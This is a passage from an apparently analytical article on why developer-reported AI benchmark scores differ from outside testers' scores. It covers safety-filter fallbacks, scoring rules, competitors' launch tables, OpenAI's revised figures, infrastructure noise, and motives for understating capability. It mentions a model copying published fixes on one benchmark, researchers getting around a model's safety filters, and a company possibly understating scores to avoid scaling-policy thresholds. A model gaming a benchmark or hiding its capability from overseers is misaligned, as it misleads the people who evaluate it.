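Anthropic counts the fallback's work as part of Fable's score, so its figures should be compared with Vals AI's main scores. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the June model 80.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Anthropic reported 84.3%, which is 3.8 points higher.

That gap is too small to show that Anthropic overstated anything. Vals AI's score is consistent with three attempts per task, which would make the standard error of the difference about 3.0 points by the shortcut formula, or 2.1 if rerun noise is half the variance the formula gives. Vals AI also ran the model at maximum effort, while Anthropic ran it at high effort. Anthropic's machines may also have raised its score slightly. GPT-5.5 scored 83% on them in mini-SWE-agent, while the maintainers of the official leaderboard got 81% with the same harness and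 effort.

No gap can be calculated for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 or SRE Bench, because Anthropic's system card has no score for it on either. Anthropic had moved on to Terminal-Bench 4.0 by September. The June figure of 84.3% is for Fable 5. Using it for Fable 5.1 would give a gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 of +0.7 with Vals AI's main score and −5.3 with the strict one, but neither is valid because they compare two different models.

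Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* lists Fable 5.1 at 91.4%, at maximum effort with the default fallback. Comparing that score with the June figure would make the mistake look even larger, because Anthropic would seem to have underreported by 7.1 points. The score is also 6.4 points above Vals AI's main score for the same model, slightly more than the difference between Vals AI's two counting rules.

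The counting rule can also reverse the sign of a valid gap. Suppose Anthropic had counted Fable 5's fallback attempts in June as failures. Its score would have dropped to 63.4% if all of those attempts had passed:

84.3 − 20.9 = 63.4.

At the other extreme, if every attempt without a fallback had passed, the score would have been 79.1%. Vals AI's 80.5% is higher than both extremes, so Anthropic would have appeared to underreport Fable 5's score by 1.4 to 17.1 points, even though the model had done the same work.

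The opposite mismatch is more likely in practice, because Anthropic includes the fallback's work and some testers do not. This lowers those testers' scores relative to Anthropic's and makes Anthropic seem to have exaggerated. The effect can be large on science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

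### The same name in June and July

Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters twice within about three weeks of its release. The first filter on work related to frontier language models altered the model's abilities while it ran. By June 11, Anthropic was handing that work to Opus instead. The change would have affected few coding benchmarks, because the filter covers a narrow set of tasks, such as building the systems that train large models.

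The second change mattered more to programmers. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new cybersecurity filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that this filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

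Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, tested Fable 5 just before its June launch and again after its return. Mercor's software benchmark, APEX-SWE, has two parts. In Integration tasks, the model must build and connect systems, and in Observability tasks, it must find faults from the kind of data that live systems produce. The June scores come from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) and the July scores from its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

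| | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, whole benchmark | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| Integration | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| Observability | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the June and July scores. Mercor gave the June score a margin of ±6.2 points. If the July margin is the same, the difference has a margin of about ±8.8 points. The true margin is probably narrower because both runs presumably used the same tasks.

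Mercor attributes the drop to the new filter, and two results support this. Nearly all of the loss came from debugging, where Anthropic had said the filter would be more intrusive. Fable 5's score also barely changed on APEX-Agents, a Mercor benchmark of professional work such as law and banking, and a general decline in the model would probably have lowered that score too. Fable 5 scored 43.3% in July, and Mercor's July post gives 43.6% for the original version. (The June post had listed 45.0%, and Mercor doesn't explain the difference, but a drop of 1.7 points would still be within the margin of error.)

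Mercor does not publish the number of attempts that the filter blocked, so the best available check is whether the filter could plausibly explain a drop of 19.3 points. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 26 points below Fable 5 on Observability. If Opus 4.8 did as well when taking over an attempt as when starting one, the new filter would have had to divert about 74% of the attempts (19.3 / 26). If every newly blocked attempt failed, 28% would have been enough (19.3 / 69.7). The true share is probably between these figures, because taking over a half-finished investigation is likely harder than starting one.

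Even the higher share is possible. When Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, which appears to involve similar work, 74% of attempts used a fallback. The two figures are close by coincidence, since the model, tasks and filter settings were all different.

The June score is also uncertain because Mercor tested the model before launch, and that version may have had looser filters than the public one. However, Artificial Analysis also had early access, and in its tests the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, so at least one early tester had working filters.

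The retest shows why the date of an outside score matters. If Anthropic tightens a filter after publishing a score, later testers will get a lower one and the gap will turn negative. Loosening a filter will turn the gap positive, which will look like underreporting. Benchmarks can change too. Fable 5 scored 72.9% on CursorBench in June and 70.5% in Anthropic's September card, but Cursor had released a new version of the benchmark in between, so comparing the two scores doesn't show whether the filters had any effect.

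### Which score answers which question

| Question | Score to use | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What can the weights do? | Mythos without filters | 88.0% (Mythos 5, Anthropic) |
| What does a customer with a fallback get? | Fable, with the fallback's work included | 84.3% (Fable 5, Anthropic); 80.5% (Fable 5, Vals AI) |
| What does an API customer without a fallback get? | Fable, with blocked attempts as failures | 79.0% (Fable 5.1, Vals AI) |
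| What does a vetted cybersecurity user get? | Mythos with that user's permissions | About 88.0% (Mythos 5, Anthropic) |

The first row is the hardest to check. Mythos 5 was not on general sale, so ordinary outside testers could not rerun the test that produced the 88.0% score. Anthropic got that score from the weights using a simple harness at high effort, and another setup might get a higher one.

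The strict Fable score counts only work done without help from another model, and it treats every blocked task as a failure. On SRE Bench, 195 of Fable 5.1's 262 attempts were blocked, so they count as failures regardless of the quality of the work. The score is useful to a company that plans to call the API without a fallback, but it is a poor measure of the model's underlying ability, which can be much higher.

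Vetted users do not all get the same product either. At the June launch, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 that removed the biology and chemistry filters but kept the cybersecurity filter. On a coding benchmark, this version would score roughly the same as the one ordinary customers use.

For most coding benchmarks, Anthropic does not publish the share of attempts that used a fallback. It gives no such figure for Fable 5.1's DeepSWE score, for example, so outsiders can't work out how much the filters lowered that score, if at all.

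## Scores that companies publish for each other's models

A launch table usually lists a new model's scores beside those of its rivals. Developers test their own models and take many of the other scores from leaderboards and rivals' announcements. When a developer tests a rival's model itself, the result is an outside score from a competitor. A copied score is not a second measurement, so it can't be compared with the original to find a gap.

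### Four launch tables in one week

Four companies published such tables in the first week of September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, September 1, and Meta followed on Wednesday with Muse Spark 1.3, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash that week.

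Anthropic took its rivals' scores mainly from public leaderboards and the rivals' system cards. Outside testers also produced some of the scores for Anthropic's own models. Artificial Analysis, for example, ran GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that ranks models on a points scale.

Marie found in Google's methodology notes that the company generally used the scores rivals had reported for themselves but took several rows from leaderboards. Meta combined its own runs with leaderboard and self-reported scores. It picked the highest comparable figure for each rival, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026). Meta also warned that it had configured other companies' models as well as it could, but that their developers might configure them differently.

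OpenAI's footnotes give sources for only some scores, but Marie traced others by matching the numbers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI listed the same four scores as Anthropic had for older models and Fable 5.1, and added Google's score for Gemini. Anthropic had taken one of the four, 37.3% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, from the public leaderboard.

The scores for Claude Opus 5 show how the tables fit together. Tabbit transcribed Google's figures.

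| Benchmark | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% (own run) | 51.8% (leaderboard) | – | 52.3%, later 52.6% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1824 (Artificial Analysis) | 1824 (Artificial Analysis) | 1824 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 63.6% (own run) | – | – | 63.6% (probably copied) |
| HealthBench Professional | 59.8% (own run) | – | – | 56.4% (own run) |
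| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 75.4% (own run) | 75.4% (from Anthropic) | 68.3% | 70.2% (benchmark's authors) |
| AutomationBench | 26.9% (Zapier's leaderboard) | – | 50.3% | 26.9% |

Three companies list 1824 on GDPval-AA, but that is one result from Artificial Analysis, not three tests that agree. The same is true of most of the matching scores. (On DeepSWE, too, Google and Meta list the same 74.0% for Opus 5 because both took it from Datacurve's leaderboard.)

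OpenAI and Anthropic both tested three Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations written by doctors. OpenAI reported 58.1% for Fable 5.1, 60.9% for Fable 5 and 56.4% for Opus 5, which is 2.4 to 4.0 points below Anthropic's scores of 62.1%, 63.3% and 59.8%. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8. A different grader can easily cause a gap this size, though a competitor might also prefer low scores. On DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic notes that the choice of grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the models. The three Claude models also ranked in the same order in both companies' HealthBench Professional tests.

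Even when a copied score is accurate, the new model may have had help that its rival did not. For example, OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode, which penalises unrequested changes, with an extra message telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup and excess test files. OpenAI says it based the message on one that Astra receives in Codex and did not optimise it for the benchmark. Anthropic had found that a similar instruction reduced unrequested edits by Fable 5.1, but it reported scores without the instruction to keep to the official test.

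On the main set of FrontierCode tasks, OpenAI's table lists Astra at 53.3% and Fable 5.1 at 50.9%, the score Anthropic had published for a run without the extra instruction. The instruction might account for some or all of Astra's 2.4-point lead. Anthropic openly described its choice to leave the instruction out, which probably made its reported score lower than the model could have achieved.

Column headings can be misleading too. The scores OpenAI lists under "Fable" for ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also removed the benchmark's six-hour limit for its own two models, but says they work fast enough that this makes little difference.

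### AutomationBench: 26.9% or 50.3% for the same model

The largest discrepancy that week was on AutomationBench, an agent benchmark that tests business workflows, not software engineering. Its scores are therefore not evidence about whether developers underreport coding ability, but the same mistake in comparing scores could easily occur on a coding benchmark.

Zapier, a company whose software connects web applications, built the benchmark. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes tasks in six business areas that use 47 simulated applications, including email, messaging and customer records. An agent receives one instruction and must find the right functions in each application, follow company policies and leave the correct data in every system. The grader checks only the final state of that data.

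Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page gives much higher scores than the other two companies do.

| Model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 31.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 41.4% | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | – | 49.6% |

Anthropic took its 26.9% from Zapier's leaderboard, which probably uses a different scoring rule from the one behind Meta's figures. If Anthropic's 26.9% were a reported score and Meta's 50.3% an outside score on the same test, the gap would be +23.4 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between OpenAI's figure and Meta's would be +28.6 points. Both would be larger than Cursor's 17.9-point gap for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro.

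Zapier's leaderboard scores each task as pass or fail, and an agent passes only if it satisfies every check Zapier wrote for the task. Artificial Analysis runs a second leaderboard on Zapier's private tasks and gives partial credit. Its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) divides the checks into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which are business rules it must not break. The main score is the share of objectives a model completes without breaking any guardrails.

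If an agent achieves nine of a task's ten objectives without breaking a guardrail, it gets no credit under Zapier's rule but credit for nine objectives under the other rule.

The difference adds up because the tasks have so many checks. Artificial Analysis counts 657 tasks and nearly 12,000 checks, or about 18 per task. If an agent satisfied each check 93% of the time, and failures were independent, it would pass

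0.93¹⁸ ≈ 27%

of the tasks. That is about what Opus 5 scored on Zapier's leaderboard. Real failures tend to occur together, because an agent that misunderstands a task fails several checks at once, so Opus 5 probably satisfied less than 93% of the checks.

Claude Fable 5 scored 17.05% on Zapier's leaderboard and 48.6% on Artificial Analysis's. Part of the difference comes from safety filters. When a filter intervened, Zapier gave Fable 5 zero for the task, while Artificial Analysis let Opus 4.8 take over, which happened on about 18% of tasks. If the filters had blocked the same share of tasks in Zapier's run, and Opus 4.8 had passed every one of them, Fable 5's score there would have risen only to about 35%. The scoring rule could account for most of the remaining 13.6 points.

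Meta does not give the scoring rule or the source for its AutomationBench row, but its numbers fit the partial-credit scale. In July, Artificial Analysis had measured Opus 4.8 at 48.5% and GPT-5.5 at 42.1%, so 50.3% for Opus 5 and 46.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol would be modest improvements on the previous models. Meta could instead have run the benchmark itself, perhaps on different tasks or with a higher limit than Artificial Analysis's 50 turns per task. But a higher turn limit alone is unlikely to almost double one model's score and more than double another's.

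Anthropic reported a pass rate of 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's table gives 18.1%. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) also listed 18.1% in July. The 1.5-point difference amounts to about ten of the 657 tasks, and two runs could easily differ by that much.

Mixing scores from different scales can reverse a ranking. In October, AnotherWrapper's *AutomationBench leaderboard* (2026), a page that compares models' scores and prices, ranked Muse Spark 1.3 above GPT-6 Astra, with 49.4% against 41.4%. OpenAI's and Meta's tables both include Opus 5. Astra leads it by 14.5 points in OpenAI's table, where the Claude scores match Zapier's, while Muse Spark trails it by 0.7 points in Meta's. If each table applies a single scoring rule to all its models, Astra is probably well ahead of Muse Spark.

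### OSWorld 2.0: a lower score from Meta

A company trying to make its rivals look weak would not have chosen the higher AutomationBench scores. But Meta reported a lower score for Opus 5 than Anthropic did on OSWorld 2.0, another agent benchmark outside software engineering. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks in which a model operates a Linux desktop through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

OSWorld has two scores. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the model reaches, and the strict score counts only tasks where it reaches every checkpoint. Anthropic reported 75.4% partial and 39.6% strict for Opus 5, while Meta listed 68.3% and 31.4% for the same model. Both companies labelled the two scores clearly, so confusing one score with the other can't explain the difference.

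The tasks probably differed. Anthropic used the August release of the benchmark, with later fixes by its authors and further repairs to setup and grading that Anthropic had reported to them. Such repairs can raise a score because a broken grader may reject correct work. Anthropic reran Opus 5 under these conditions and warned against directly comparing the results with those from earlier releases. According to Zeeb (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*, Anthropic also left rivals out of its OSWorld comparison for that reason.

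Google copied the 75.4% into its table anyway. That comparison is fair only if Google tested Gemini on the same repaired tasks. OpenAI avoided the problem by using a score of 70.2% for Opus 5, which the benchmark's creators had measured with the official settings. That score comes from a subset of tasks that works without internet access, and OpenAI used the same subset for its own models.

Meta published its table a day after Anthropic's and may have prepared its OSWorld figures earlier, from an older release. Meta says it chooses the highest comparable score, but that policy would not have required it to use 75.4%, because Anthropic had said that score was not comparable with older ones. By strict score, Muse Spark leads Opus 5 by 0.6 points in Meta's table, but it would have trailed by 7.6 points if Meta had used Anthropic's figure.

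### The changing scores on OpenAI's Astra page

OpenAI's table changed several times within about a day of its release. Forlini (2026) reconstructed the changes from copies in an internet archive for the Fortune magazine article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, then took it down. By the time most readers could open it later that afternoon, several scores had changed. Some changed again the next day, and OpenAI has since restored several of them to their original values.

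| Test | Model | First version | Revised version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
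| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The version in OpenAI's table has 41 private problems, according to The Aggregate Digest, so Fable 5.1's successive scores of 87.8%, 78% and 83% correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solved problems. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, or 40 problems. The revision widened Astra's lead from four problems to eight, and OpenAI then partly reversed it, which reduced the lead to six.

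Chance could explain a drop of four problems if the scores came from two separate runs. The shortcut formula gives a standard error of about 8 points for the difference, or 6 if half of the variance is rerun noise. But chance would not explain why OpenAI replaced one score with another, and Forlini reports no specific reason for the change.

The coding figures changed less. Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. An earlier copy of OpenAI's table, made by the AI company Vellum, lists 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, the same scores Anthropic reported. OpenAI now lists 52.6% and 44.5%. The new Fable 5 score matches the one Anthropic had cited from the public leaderboard, so OpenAI probably replaced a developer's score with an outside one, raising its rival's result by 2.5 points.

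OpenAI told Fortune that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the harness and the run. It said it had corrected the post to give its best estimate of how the available models perform and to let users compare them meaningfully. Separate research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team, which publishes them.

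OpenAI raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to more than 99.9% on the published page. It gave similar reasons for this change, saying that it always verifies evaluations before publication and that adjustments between drafts are normal. It also pointed out that the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, had independently measured 99.9% with a powerful harness. Astra scored 63% with the foundation's standard harness.

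OpenAI first said it took the page down because of a fault in its publishing software, then because of an internet outage. It finally said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark scores.

Outside experts disagreed about how much to read into the changes. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that better scores help its marketing. They also criticised Astra's system card for giving almost no details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because the model version, settings and grading often shift in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

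OpenAI's revisions on FrontierMath made Astra look better against its rivals, but those on HealthBench Professional and Terminal-Bench helped Anthropic's models. OpenAI also undid the changes on FrontierMath and the hallucination test. A rushed and poorly documented process would explain this pattern at least as well as a plan to mislead readers, but Chen's proposal would have made it much easier to tell which it was.

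### Reasoning levels that customers could not use

OpenAI gave a more specific reason for the change in GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. In the internal version, a model must build a working attack from each of 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, or from an average of 1.1 flaws to 2.3.

The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI did not sell for Sol, so the company told Forlini it was considering a return to 5.5%. It later restored that score but gave a different explanation in a footnote, which attributed the 5.5% to the benchmark's 300-turn limit and said customers using Sol's maximum level would not face that limit. At similar settings, the model scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

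The two explanations are hard to reconcile. The first implies that customers could not get the performance behind the 11.5%, while the footnote implies that they could get more than the 5.5%. OpenAI may have meant that the 11.5% run used both an unreleased reasoning level and looser limits. If the footnote is right, OpenAI's main table understates the performance customers can get from its older model, though OpenAI discloses this in the footnote. The lower figure also makes Astra's improvement look larger, because Astra's score of 39.0% is about seven times 5.5% but only 3.4 times 11.5%.

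Meta published scores for Muse Spark 1.3 at "max" reasoning, a level it was holding back for more safety testing, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*. Customers could use only the lower levels, including "xhigh", which TechRepublic says Artificial Analysis tested for its overall index.

An unreleased level can therefore produce a gap in either direction. If a developer reports its score at that level, outside testers have to use a weaker setting and will usually get a lower score, as could happen with Muse Spark. If the developer reports scores only for the levels it sells and releases the stronger one later, outside testers may then get a higher score than the developer originally announced, even though the announced score was accurate for the product on sale at launch.

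Unreleased reasoning levels can also distort comparisons between a company's own models. Meta lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Muse Spark 1.2 at 82.9%, but it ran the newer model at max and the older one at xhigh. Some of the 5.9-point improvement may come from the extra reasoning, which customers could not yet use. Meta would have to publish a score for version 1.3 at xhigh to separate the effect of the extra reasoning from that of the new model.

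## Why a developer's figure can be too low

The table below sorts the main cases by cause. "Supported" means the evidence suggests the cause accounts for most of the gap. "Possible" means the cause could account for much of the gap, but nobody has shown that it does. "Ruled out" means the cause can't account for most of the gap.

| Case and outside source | Gap | Chance | Harness or machines | Version or scoring rule | Copied answers | Safety filters | Caution | Deliberate |
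|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, DeepSWE (Datacurve) | +4.8 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Ruled out | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Opus 4.8, SWE-Bench Pro (Cursor) | +17.9 | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out | Supported | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Opus 5, SWE-bench Verified (Vals AI) | +1.0 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
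| Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Vals AI) | −3.8 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, SWE-bench Verified (Vals AI) | +15.8 (invalid) | Ruled out | Ruled out | Supported | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Opus 5, AutomationBench (Meta) | +23.4 (invalid) | Ruled out | Possible | Supported | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

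Evidence supports a cause for each of the three gaps above ten points. In one, Opus 4.8 copied published fixes, and the other two comparisons used mismatched model versions or scoring rules. The remaining gaps are under five points, so small that almost anything could explain them. The table has no column for memorised answers because they raise both the developer's and the outside tester's scores. None of these scores depends on an unreleased reasoning level.

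"Deliberate" is possible for every valid positive gap and supported for none. Machines, timing and caution are easier to investigate than intent.

### Memory and processor limits

A coding agent uses memory and processor time for everything it runs, so a test machine with too little of either can lower the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The company's scores did not match the official leaderboard, though Anthropic does not say whether they were higher or lower. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

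The benchmark's maintainers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has one setting for the amount it reserves for a container and another for the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard used a service that let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

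Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, in the same harness, under six resource settings. The strictest setting (1x) killed any container that exceeded the recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

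Fewer crashes explain only part of the six points. Between 1x and 3x, the error rate fell by 3.7 points but the score hardly changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no cap, the error rate fell by only 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had passed, more than two points of that rise must have had another cause.

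According to Anthropic, generous limits let the model use approaches that would otherwise fail. One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install many Python data science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Changing the limit can therefore change which model does better.

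The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic tried memory limits of up to five times the baseline on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score was 1.54 points higher at 5x than at 1x. The effect went in the same direction for several of Anthropic's own models, but the company did not test other companies' models rigorously.

Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model slows down when traffic is heavy, though they did not measure this. A developer can reserve hardware for its tests, which outside testers can't easily do. This should usually make the developer's score higher.

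A six-point effect like the one on Terminal-Bench could explain the whole 4.8-point gap on DeepSWE, but only if Anthropic's limits were close to the strict end and Datacurve's close to the loose end. DeepSWE tasks look more like those in SWE-bench, though, since the agent edits a repository and runs its tests. An effect of 1.54 points, as on SWE-bench, would explain about a third of the gap.

Machine limits probably explain little of the DeepSWE gap, unless DeepSWE's tasks need much more memory than SWE-bench's. Anthropic published this experiment in February, more than five months before it released Opus 5, so it knew about the problem and how to fix it. By June, GPT-5.5 had scored two points higher on Anthropic's machines than its official score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so their limits don't seem to have been unusually strict.

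Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points until testers have documented and matched their configurations. By that standard, the one-point gap for Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified needs no further explanation.

### Figures fixed at launch

A developer has to settle on a figure by launch day and seldom revisits it. Outside testers can keep improving their setups for months. Epoch AI's February overhaul, for example, raised the scores of models already on sale. Over time, this tends to raise outside scores relative to the developer's.

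Datacurve released version 1.1 of DeepSWE in June, and Anthropic published its score for Opus 5 on July 24, so Anthropic had at most eight weeks to get the new version working while it prepared a launch. An unfinished setup could therefore have lowered the score, for example if its time limit suited the previous model. An earlier version of the model can't be the cause, because the system card's scores are for the final one.

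Anthropic's later scores are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. Its reported DeepSWE score rose by 6.9 points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but Anthropic may have improved the model, the setup or both. It could find out by rerunning Opus 5 in the setup it used in November. If Opus 5 scored about 73%, the July setup would be the likely cause of the low figure.

Launch documents sometimes contain mistakes. Two days after it released Fable 5, Anthropic corrected several figures in the system card in which "Mythos" appeared instead of "Fable". It had also listed the wrong effort level for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business. These were labelling errors, not wrong scores, but a similar mistake could put a score for the wrong effort level in a table.

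A score from an earlier version can also be too high. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, according to the newsletter thezvi. If Anthropic had published research scores from that early version, outside testers would probably have measured lower scores on the released one.

### Cautious reporting

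Some developers choose methods that give lower figures than they could defend. Averaging is the most common. Anthropic averaged five trials for Opus 5 on DeepSWE when it could have published the best one. Using the same estimate of rerun noise as before, with half the variance that the shortcut formula gives, a single pass through the 113 tasks has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.688 × 0.312 / 113) ≈ 3.1 points.

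The best of five such runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so publishing it would have added about 3.6 points, raised the score to roughly 72.4% and closed most of the gap with Datacurve's 73.6%. Averaging makes a developer's score look low only when compared with someone else's best result, and Datacurve averages its runs too, so averaging doesn't explain the gap.

Discarding suspect passes has a larger effect. If Anthropic blocked access to the published fixes on SWE-Bench Pro, that alone could account for most of the 17.9 points. A plain setup can also lower a score, as when Anthropic ran FrontierCode without an instruction it knew would reduce unrequested edits.

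A cautious company can publish a high figure with a warning instead of reporting a lower one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

When a company explains a cautious choice, as Anthropic did for FrontierCode, that is good evidence that it isn't trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic did not explain its SWE-Bench Pro setup, so readers can't tell whether the low score reflects caution.

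### Why a company might want a lower score

Anthropic has promised to take stronger precautions as its AI becomes more capable. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds, including one for how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal by the time it reaches that threshold, and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. This work is expensive and could slow researchers down, so a company that isn't ready for it has a reason to prefer measurements below the threshold.

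Governments can also restrict powerful models. The export controls that took Fable 5 off the market in June were not a response to a benchmark score, but after that experience its developer might not want to advertise how capable its next model was, especially at skills close to hacking.

Developers also withhold information because of competitors, as Anthropic has admitted doing. After METR studied Anthropic's research in the autumn, the company removed much of the evidence from the public report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A high benchmark score reveals much less, but rivals can still learn from it what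 is achievable.

Developers may also face few consequences when outside testers contradict their figures. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that pointed to a significant safety risk, 154 (86%) received no specific public response from the company. The study covers safety findings, not benchmark scores, and a company may fix a problem without announcing it. Still, if companies can leave findings like these unanswered, they are unlikely to worry much about a leaderboard score that differs by five points from the one they published at launch.

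### Why it would rarely make sense

Developers have a strong commercial incentive not to understate their models' scores. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, considers this growth slow by the company's standards and attributes that partly to a period when the practical quality of its models suffered compared with rivals'. He names Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 as models that people disliked. Two of these have the best-known positive gaps, and Anthropic had little reason to make either look weaker.

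The approaching share listing made good news even more valuable to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware noted that the company published figures on its own progress days after it filed to go public. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least specified coding tasks had reached 76% in May, up 50 points in six months. On a recurring test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster, the speedup had risen from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. Those figures were out by early July, a few weeks before Anthropic released Opus 5, so the company was already preparing its listing by then. It would be odd to promote its coding progress to investors and then deliberately understate a coding benchmark score by five points.

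Anthropic's system cards don't read like attempts to avoid attention either. In April, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview showed a "striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks. In September, it announced that Fable 5.1 "advances the frontier in coding". In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported a FrontierBench score 1.1 points above the outside testers' score. If Anthropic had been hiding coding ability, it would have had to hide it on DeepSWE but not on a similar test in the same card.

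Reporting a low score on purpose would not hide a model's ability, because anyone with enough money can rerun a public benchmark. A regulator or competitor can see on Datacurve's leaderboard that Opus 5 scores 73.6% on DeepSWE, whatever Anthropic publishes. Customers who read only the launch table would see the lower figure, so Anthropic would lose sales.

A company that wanted to appear less capable would do better to understate results that outsiders can't check, such as scores on internal benchmarks or for unreleased models. The known gaps are on public coding benchmarks, which counts against deliberate understatement as their cause. But this is little evidence of what companies do elsewhere, because outsiders can't measure a gap there.

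### Evidence that would settle it

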